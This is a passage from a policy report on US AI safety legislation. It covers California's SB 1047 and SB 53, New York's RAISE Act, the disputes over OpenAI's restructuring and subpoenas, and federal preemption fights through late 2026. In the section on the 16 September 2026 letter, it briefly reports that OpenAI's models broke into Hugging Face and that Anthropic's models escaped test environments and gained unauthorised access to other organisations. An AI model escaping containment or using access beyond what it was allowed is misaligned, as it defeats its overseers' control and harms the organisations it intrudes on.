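These measures attracted support, but the legislative record does not show whether Wiener offered them in exchange for it. The Latino Community Foundation, which funds Latino-led nonprofits, devoted most of its letter to CalCompute and fair pricing and mentioned the safety rules only briefly. It wrote that "a handful of powerful corporations" increasingly dominate the technology industry, and that Latino nonprofits and small businesses could be left behind.

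Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, supported the bill partly because it protected whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The protection covered contractors as well as employees.

The coalition grew as the bill moved through the legislature. In April, most supporters on the Senate's list were safety groups and small technology companies, though the list also included a council of ironworkers' unions. By July, supporters also included SEIU California, a large service workers' union; Consumer Watchdog; the Latino Community Foundation; and TechEquity, which campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers and housing. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. So did two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and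 Oakland Privacy.

These groups did not have to agree about existential risk. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible. He pointed to more ordinary disasters, such as hackers using AI to disable critical infrastructure. Accountable Tech (2024), which campaigns against the largest technology companies, mentioned no such disaster in its statement supporting the bill. It complained about political deepfakes and disinformation, and said the bill would force "Big Tech developers to prioritize our safety over their race for profits".

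### SB 1047's duties and amendments

The final bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, and to versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. The calculation threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) describes the main duties. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year.

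To get the bill this far, Wiener removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, criminal penalties for lying to the state, and a stricter standard requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic had suggested some of the amendments, and Fortune (2024) reports that it became more supportive after Wiener accepted several of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

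The concessions made some of his allies less enthusiastic. The founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants companies to disclose their training data, had admired the original bill, but by August they compared it to a lapdog (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024, *California SB 1047*). They objected that the state's attorney general could no longer sue a negligent developer before something went wrong. Their objection was slightly too harsh, because the bill still allowed penalties when a model posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty for a first offence could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for later offences could reach 30%.

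The competition measures also became weaker. The legislature's summary of the final bill does not mention the pricing rules. CalCompute became a group of advisers who would plan a computing cluster, and only if the legislature later provided money. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business and free-market groups objected that CalCompute had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study".

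Opponents argued that the bill could itself concentrate power. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, wrote on behalf of dozens of AI companies that it could undermine competition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would entrench the largest developers. Many researchers and companies also feared it would harm open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wiener answered that most start-ups would have no new duties, because they would never train a model costing $100 million.

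### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but thought the bill might give people a false sense of security by covering only the most expensive models. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

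Many accountability groups care about those uses. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, had similarly complained that the bill dealt with "hypothetical" risks instead of misinformation, discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs. Wiener replied that other bills covered many of these problems. The legislature was indeed considering such bills in 2024, including one against discrimination by automated decision tools, but a coalition for SB 1047 could not promise its partners that they would pass.

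### What SB 53 requires

Newsom asked experts for advice, and in 2025 Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored this bill as well, and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law largely lets each company decide what its plan contains. Wiener had wanted developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, but SB 53 does not require this.

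All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries are confidential, but the rule is of particular interest to safety advocates who worry about a few people keeping the most capable systems to themselves.

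The bill lost several provisions in the weeks before it passed. The table compares the stronger summer version, described in the July edition of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), with the version that passed. In the September edition, the committee lists most of the changes and says Wiener made them "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Summer 2025 | As passed |
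|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue that triggers the strictest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | The attorney general could make them | A state department may only recommend them |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
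| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| People killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. The loss of the audits probably matters most, because the state must now rely largely on what companies report about themselves and what employees disclose. The smaller penalty also weakens the law, since a company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that for a single violation, and the amount would be negligible for the largest developers.

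### Public computing and whistleblowers

SB 53 kept CalCompute and gave accountability groups a formal role in planning it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the planning group has fourteen members: three from labour organisations, three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists, four from universities and laboratories, and four technology experts. The group must recommend how CalCompute can use the state's existing public employees, which gave unions a further reason to support the bill.

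In their joint letter, the Secure AI Project and its partners argued that CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster, would help small start-ups and "democratize AI research". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the letter and gives the state's estimate that planning the cluster would cost $2.5 million. The law requires a plan by January 2027 but provides no money to build the cluster.

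CalCompute resembles the computing cluster that Gebru's institute hopes to share with other small organisations, though the state would own CalCompute and Californians would be its main users. Like SB 1047, SB 53 lets the University of California accept private donations to run CalCompute, even though one commenter on the earlier bill had warned that such money would probably come from the largest technology companies and could lead to regulatory capture. SB 53 also lacks pricing rules like those Economic Security California Action wanted in 2024.

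Whistleblower protection also survived in reduced form. An employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents can warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, or report that the company has broken the law. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates on any investigation. Outside auditors and people hired to test models for dangerous behaviour lost their protection when Wiener removed contractors from the bill. Even the earlier version would have done little for the Kenyan labellers, because it covered only contractors who assess catastrophic risks. Neither bill dealt with labellers' pay or their exposure to disturbing material.

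SB 53 does not treat concentration of power as a danger in itself either. The committee's staff warned in their analysis that a few companies dominate frontier AI, and quoted Hendrycks on how people who control powerful systems could use them to suppress dissent. But under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, or a system evading control. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count. A company could therefore monopolize the industry, or help the government watch everyone in California, without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

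### Support and opposition in 2025

The concessions reduced opposition and helped SB 53 become law. Well over a hundred companies and associations had opposed SB 1047 by July 2024, but the Assembly's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 listed only nine organisations as opponents, four of which would have accepted the bill with further changes. The legislature passed it that month, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

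Anthropic supported SB 53 more warmly than it had SB 1047. In its letter, it contrasted the new disclosure rules with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by abandoning them. The sponsors similarly called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

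This is a reasonable argument if a company might otherwise weaken its safety practices to keep up with a rival. It also means Anthropic was supporting a law that would require little new work from it. Some critics distrust any safety law that an AI company likes, but the evidence here is mixed, because most industry associations still objected.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups argued that the revenue threshold made no sense as a safety measure because a small company can build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what smaller companies can do. Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The threshold is easier to defend as a political compromise, since it spares start-ups and lets anti-monopoly groups support a law aimed at the largest companies. Safety advocates might still prefer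 a law that covers every developer with a dangerous enough model.

Not all the supporters shared AI Now's suspicion of the race with China. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, which advises families about media and technology, used the race to argue for regulation. In *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, he says that Americans must trust AI if the country is to "win the AI race".

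### Who signed

The next table groups the organisations that the Assembly recorded as supporting SB 1047 in July 2024 and SB 53 in September 2025. This report's author grouped them by what each mainly works on. The table counts each organisation once, although the Assembly's SB 1047 list includes one organisation twice and its SB 53 list includes Encode three times.

| Kind of organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
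|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 15 | 15 |
| Labour | 2 | 3 |
| Consumer or anti-monopoly | 3 | 5 |
| Civil rights, including privacy and digital rights | 1 | 3 |
| Children, youth and families | 0 | 11 |
| Decolonial | 0 | 0 |
| Companies, investors, universities and others | 26 | 17 |
| **Total** | **47** | **54** |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Encode is listed as a safety group but could also go with the youth organisations. The Latino Community Foundation, the only civil-rights entry for SB 1047, is as much a charitable funder as a rights group. "Consumer or anti-monopoly" includes general critics of the technology industry, such as Tech Oversight California. Companies are in the last row, even those with a strong interest in safety, such as Anthropic. Moving a few names would change the smaller numbers, but there would still be no decolonial organisations.

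Safety groups were the largest identifiable bloc behind both bills, though only five of the fifteen were the same. The number of labour, consumer and civil-rights groups rose from six to eleven. The biggest change was the arrival of eleven organisations concerned with children and families, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. SB 53 has no rules specifically for children, so these groups probably joined because they wanted AI companies to be generally more open. In all, thirteen organisations supported both bills, including SEIU California, the ironworkers, TechEquity and the Future of Life Institute.

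Two other groups became more supportive of state AI bills. Oakland Privacy moved from conditional support for SB 1047 to full support for SB 53. The Transparency Coalition also supported SB 53, even though it was weaker than SB 1047, which its founders had called a lapdog.

AI Now and DAIR are not on these lists. Coding Rights and Tierra Común, two of the groups whose leaders signed the digital-justice letter in 2023, are also missing. An organisation may be absent for reasons other than refusing to support a bill. It may have no staff in California, may not work on state laws, or may have backed the bill without registering. Accountable Tech asked Californians to phone their legislators about SB 1047 in August 2024, too late for the July list.

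Even lists of SB 53's supporters made within days of each other differ. The Senate's list, which its staff checked on 9 September 2025, includes the California Democratic Party but not Anthropic. The Assembly's analysis for a hearing two days later includes Anthropic but not the party.

The lists show that safety advocates formed a working coalition with unions, consumer groups and rights groups in California, and the groups behind it helped to pass a law. Nothing in the record suggests that decolonial organisations took part, and the bills offered little on the issues those organisations write about most, such as labellers' conditions, the taking of data, and data centres' use of land and water.

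### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents, but it was stricter. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident and faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Accountable Tech welcomed the vote and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill.

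Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 much more closely. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

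In both states, supporters gave up most of the financial penalty to get a governor's signature. The similar rules make compliance easier for companies that operate across the country and give other states a model to copy. They also show how much influence the industry had over the result. A federal rule on the same subject could still override, or preempt, even these lighter laws.

### The campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring

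Safety advocates and Californian nonprofits also opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. In December 2024, it proposed to end that control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public interest as well as profit, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have tried to stop the plan.

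Two groups petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware in spring 2025. In the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers including Hinton and Russell asked them to keep the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI. The signatories argued that the nonprofit's board had a legal duty to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' returns, and that this duty would matter most if OpenAI built AI more capable than people.

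The other petition came from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, including the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. The coalition was more concerned with OpenAI's charitable assets. It believed OpenAI had built its business with the benefits of charitable status, so the business's value belonged partly to the public. California had dealt with a similar case in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company and regulators made it put about $3 billion into new foundations.

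The two petitions supported each other, but the groups behind them could have disagreed if OpenAI had offered to pay a full and fair price to end the nonprofit's control. Local nonprofits might have gained one of the richest foundations in the world, independent of the company and able to spend money on housing or health, but safety advocates would have lost the control they were trying to protect. The groups did not have to resolve this conflict while OpenAI's original plan threatened both the control and the money.

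In May 2025, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control. It completed a revised restructuring in October, after the two attorneys general had negotiated commitments on safety and governance and decided not to oppose it. The nonprofit can appoint the new company's directors and received about a quarter of its shares. Safety advocates had preserved the nonprofit's formal control, but nearly the same people sat on both boards, so it was doubtful that the nonprofit would often overrule the company. The local nonprofits got a very wealthy foundation, but it was still tied to OpenAI.

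### OpenAI's subpoenas

During the dispute, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. These nonprofits included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was also trying to block the restructuring.

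Nathan Calvin had moved to Encode by then. In October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode.

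OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk's role, since he is both a competitor and a past donor to the Future of Life Institute. That does not explain why it needed an advocate's messages about a state law. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Among the groups that received demands, the San Francisco Foundation could afford lawyers, but The Midas Project had only a tiny staff to search its records and respond to one of the world's most valuable private companies.

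## The fight over US federal law: preemption and binding standards

Congress can override state AI laws such as California's SB 53, and since May 2025 Republican leaders and the Trump administration have tried several ways to override them. Opponents of algorithmic discrimination, children's groups and AI safety advocates wanted states to pass different laws, but a broad federal ban on state AI laws threatened all of those laws, so all three groups fought it. By September 2026, some of them were also asking Congress for the same binding rules.

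### The Senate's closed forums

Campaigners had turned to the states partly because Congress had passed no general AI law. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "insight forums", where senators heard from executives, researchers, union leaders and civil-society groups. The roadmap that followed in May 2024 listed policies for committees to consider and proposed $32 billion for AI research and development.

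The directors of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted pressure for new laws into a process dominated by industry. They feared that the companies that own computing infrastructure would receive much of the $32 billion and become more powerful. They wanted fair competition, protection for the people AI harms most, and rules that make companies show a product is safe before releasing it. Safety advocates were requesting similar rules in California that spring.

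Congress might have passed nothing even without the forums, since it has failed for years to agree on a general privacy law. But AI Now was right that the process produced no binding rules, and the states went ahead on their own.

### The proposed ten-year ban

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ban on state AI laws to a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. According to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, the ban would have prevented state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems."

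This wording explains why so many groups objected. "Automated decision systems" include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets benefits, which Colorado had regulated in 2024 to prevent discrimination. "Artificial intelligence systems" include companion chatbots for children and deepfake programs. "Artificial intelligence models" include the frontier models addressed by bills then before the California and New York legislatures, and the ban would have made both bills unenforceable even if they passed. Keesing and Sunderland (2025) estimate in *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction* that hundreds of existing laws were at risk.

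A civil-rights group therefore stood to lose a law it already had, and a safety group stood to lose the chance to get one it wanted. Both could oppose preemption without agreeing on which dangers were worst or what a good law would say.

Amba Kak, AI Now's other co-executive director, testified against the ban before a House subcommittee on 21 May. The other three witnesses came from the R Street Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and a venture-capital firm (Tech Policy Press, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*). Kak said the ban would leave American consumers with even less protection than they had (Broadband Breakfast (2025)). She also accused the largest technology companies of rigging the AI market and said workers faced the biggest risks, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies Before the House Committee* (2025). Her argument was about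 company power and did not depend on anyone losing control of AI.

Supporters of the ban said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. This is also partly an argument about concentration of power, because start-ups, unlike Google, cannot afford lawyers in every state. The argument has since weakened for frontier models, because the state laws apply mainly to the largest developers and New York has amended its law to resemble California's. It is stronger for discrimination laws, which differ more from state to state and affect many small businesses.

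The House passed the budget bill, including the ban, by 215 votes to 214 the morning after the hearing. Opposition was already broad. Tech Oversight Project's *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners* (2025) called the ban one of the industry lobby's "most brazen power grabs yet". More than 100 organisations, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors signed letters against it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it, calling a ten-year moratorium too blunt.

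In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states enforcing AI laws would lose federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state has a law against cloning musicians' voices, but she withdrew from the deal. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, cites the vote as proof of how unpopular the ban was. But the margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once his deal had collapsed, and most Republicans had been willing to pass the ban a few days earlier.

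### The People's AI Action Plan

Three weeks later, on 22 July, AI Now and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan. They timed it for the day before the White House published its own AI Action Plan, which told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding how much discretionary funding to give it.

Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight* describes the members as technology, economic-justice, consumer, labour, environmental-justice and civil-society organisations. It does not list AI safety. AI Now's directors said the largest technology companies had written the White House plan to promote AI "that's used on us, not by us" (Common Dreams). The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, gives its reasons for joining in *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan*, which blames "Big Tech and Big Oil"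 and warns of deeper inequality and threats to free speech and reliable news.

The coalition's members agreed on who should benefit from AI and offered their own policies to achieve this. This made the coalition easy to join, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025) later put the number of organisations at more than 130. It also made the plan harder to turn into a bill, because a union and an environmental group could both sign without agreeing on what Congress should do first.

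The plan is closer to decolonial critique than most American campaigns on AI are, because it treats the industry's use of labour, land and energy as part of one problem. But AI Now's directors described the plan's purpose as putting "the needs of everyday Americans over corporate profits", which leaves out people in other countries affected by many of the same companies, such as data labellers in Kenya.

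### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption in Congress, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the version lawmakers passed dealt with how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, answered that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That is correct, since an executive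 order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a statute, but it can make a state's law expensive to keep.

Colorado is the clearest example. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's anti-discrimination law. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notifying people about the use of AI, and EPIC complained that it drops many of the old law's safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were only part of the cause. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

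The AI Now Institute made another objection to the order on its website about data centres, arguing that the administration wants to override state and local authority so that companies can build data centres faster. The institute suggests that Congress use its control over spending to supervise federal loans, grants and tax incentives for these projects. Communities that want a say over their land and water therefore have an interest in this fight, even if they don't know about SB 53.

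### Narrower proposals in 2026

The 2026 proposals differ mainly in how many state laws they would displace. The table lists the main ones, using information from Broadband Breakfast, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

| Month | Proposal | State laws it would displace | Status in late November 2026 |
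|---|---|---|---|
| March | White House legislative framework | Those stricter than a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation to Congress |
| March | GUARDRAILS Act, from House and Senate Democrats | None, as it would forbid federal preemption | Not passed |
| June | Great American AI Act | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Discussion draft |
| July | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Those that conflict with "a federal regulatory scheme" | Proposed, after a 2–0 vote to seek comments |
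| July | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | In committee |
| November | Revised outline of the FRONTIER Act | Only those weaker than the federal law | Outline |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote the 269-page June draft with four colleagues. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 does, and they could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states would lose for three years their power to regulate how models are developed, but could still regulate how they are used.

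Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for that kind of disclosure in 2023, so the draft threatened a measure they wanted as well as the frontier laws that safety groups supported.

Brad Carson, president of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the minimum that states now enforce into a maximum. His group bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but did not think it justified taking power from the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls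 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labour.

The same six members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill would let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary would have to justify the restriction if the developer asked for a hearing. Developers who broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would not affect generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, or the states' own purchasing.

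With these exceptions, the FRONTIER Act mainly threatened the laws that safety advocates had worked for. The 2025 ban would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its discrimination law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could still punish an employer whose hiring software discriminated, or regulate chatbots for children, but it could not add the audits that Wiener had removed from SB 53. Accountability groups could have accepted this bargain, just as a safety group could have accepted the European Union's delay of its rules on hiring and policing.

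They still had some reason to object. A company that adapts a model for hospitals might count as both a developer and a user of AI, and Broadband Breakfast says courts might read "developer" broadly. If they do, an exception for civil-rights law would protect less than it seems to.

### The letter of 16 September 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Whistleblowers at AI companies also came forward. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for members of both parties with Hinton and Tegmark.

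On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Schumer and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, which contains three demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and how companies develop them. Companies should have no choice about taking part.
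- Federal law should set a minimum, and states should remain free to go further.

Seven or eight of the organisations work mainly on AI safety, depending on how one classifies Humans in Control. They include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The other organisations are mostly accountability groups, such as Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Demand Progress Action and the Tech Oversight Project. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also signed. The individual signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

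This was a full coalition, because the organisations signed a common list of demands. It also shows that the alliance against preemption could last even when preemption no longer threatened every group's laws. Consumer Reports had little to lose from a narrow federal rule on frontier models, yet it asked Congress to let states go further than such a rule.

The letter and the People's AI Action Plan clearly share one signatory, Public Citizen. Both sets of signatories distrust companies that write their own rules. But the letter deals with who sets safety standards, while the plan's backers also wanted to change who profits from AI and who pays for its energy. The letter does not cover competition, wages or data centres. Even if senators adopted all three of its demands, the same few companies could stay in charge of the industry, provided they passed their audits.

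The list does not include AI Now, DAIR, the Open Markets Institute, any trade union, or EPIC, which had opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

### Whether the wording kept groups away

The signatories may have put some of them off by telling senators that the most capable AI clearly poses serious, "plausibly existential" risks of catastrophe. The word "plausibly" makes this claim much weaker than the 2023 extinction statement, and a consumer group could sign it without predicting a disaster. Gebru could hardly have signed it, since she calls claims of existential risk overblown. AI Now thinks such claims help the leading companies. The signatories also appealed to "our national security" and praised American laboratories as global leaders, language that AI Now thinks protects those companies.

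None of the three demands depends on that sentence. The drafters could have made the same demands citing only the summer's break-ins. AI Now had asked in 2024 for companies to prove their products safe before release, and it firmly opposed federal preemption. Signatories to a joint letter all give the same reasons, but each organisation supporting SB 1047 wrote its own letter, so Accountable Tech could back that bill because of deepfakes and never mention extinction.

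However, there is no public evidence that any group refused to sign because of the wording. The organisers may not have asked AI Now or DAIR. DAIR is a small research institute that does little lobbying in Washington. AI Now was working there on other subjects, and lists testimony in June 2026 to the Senate Banking Committee and to a House subcommittee on worker protection. The omission of labour and competition could have mattered as much as the sentence on existential risk. The wording probably narrowed the list of signatories somewhat, but removing it would not have been enough to bring in a group whose main concern was working conditions.

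A week earlier, another coalition of more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had made a different request, urging the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The groups did not have to agree on AI's dangers to make this request, since people who disagree about a policy can all want to read it.

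### Industry money in the midterm elections

Bores had been the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund that supporters of the AI industry launched in August 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws and supports candidates of both parties. It raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own funds and by February 2026 planned to spend about $65 million on state races.

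AI companies funded both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Carson, who opposed Trahan's draft, co-founded the group with a former Republican congressman. The opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised more than six times Anthropic's donation in 2025. These sums are what each side had early in the campaign, not what it had spent by election day.

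A few companies and investors were spending this money to influence the laws that would bind them, an example of the problem that both safety advocates and their critics describe. Anthropic's donation helped the safety side, but a critic of corporate power could object to it on the same grounds. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress from New York, warned in March that Democrats who accepted AI money would "lose authority and trust" (WCBM). In October the group Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety regulation (Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

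### Federal law after the November elections

Congress passed neither preemption nor binding safety standards before the elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. The state laws therefore still stand, subject to the administration's lawsuits and funding conditions.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A law will still need Republican support. In a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) says Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need 60 votes to end a filibuster and 67 to override a presidential veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity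 for a Sensible Approach*, for the free-market Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to keep any new law from being strict. Some Republicans may cooperate, since seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans.

Leading Democrats now combine the concerns of several groups. In one letter, John Hickenlooper warns of "massive concentrations of wealth" and of data centres draining farmers' water, and asks colleagues to consider banning AI that improves itself without human control. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers, and a Senate debate on an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology platforms (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wants stronger export controls, which would not help countries that already struggle to get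 chips.

Parts of the industry also want federal rules. Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Whether safety advocates could work with the group would depend largely on what happened to the state laws.

The September signatories have made some progress on that question. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they protect people more than the federal law does. The current bill lapses when the new Congress meets, so she and her colleagues will have to introduce it again. They will also have to say who decides which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day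 one, but it would be much harder to compare a state law that required developers to be able to shut a model down with a federal law that required audits instead.

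## Disputed remedies: coordinated slowdowns, bans, data-centre pauses and open models

While the September signatories were asking Congress for binding standards, some of the largest AI companies were seeking an exemption from competition (antitrust) law so that they could agree among themselves how fast to develop AI. Many safety advocates had wanted the race to slow for years, but anti-monopoly campaigners thought the companies were starting to form a cartel.

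Other remedies divide people who dislike concentrated power. A ban on superintelligence, a pause on new data centres and limits on open-weight models would each weaken some companies or governments and might strengthen others.

### Why each company races

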